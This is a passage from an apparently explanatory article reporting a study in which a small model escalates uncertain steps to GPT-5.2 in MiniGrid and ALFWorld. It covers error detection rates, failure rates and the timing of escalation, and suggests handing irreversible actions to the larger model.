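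The uncertainty measure detects mistakes only moderately well, and the small model gets no help when it is confidently wrong. Piatrashyn and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label 2,411 of the small model's steps as right or wrong. A randomly chosen wrong step had higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The remaining mistakes matter more when the large model is very reliable. In MiniGrid, a grid world where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, GPT-5.2 alone failed in 1% of episodes. The combined agent failed in 5%, about a third of the 14.5% for the small model alone but five times the rate for GPT-5.2. In both environments, an episode counts as a failure when the agent has not finished within 50 steps, so the tests largely measure mistakes that waste time.

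In ALFWorld, the agent called the large model mostly late in an episode, when the small model had often already gone off course. This delay would be a greater problem if actions were irreversible. Each call also depended on the uncertainty of a single step, not on how much harm that step could do. If an agent's tools are already divided into those that read and those that change things, it could pass every irreversible action to the large model, however sure the small one is.
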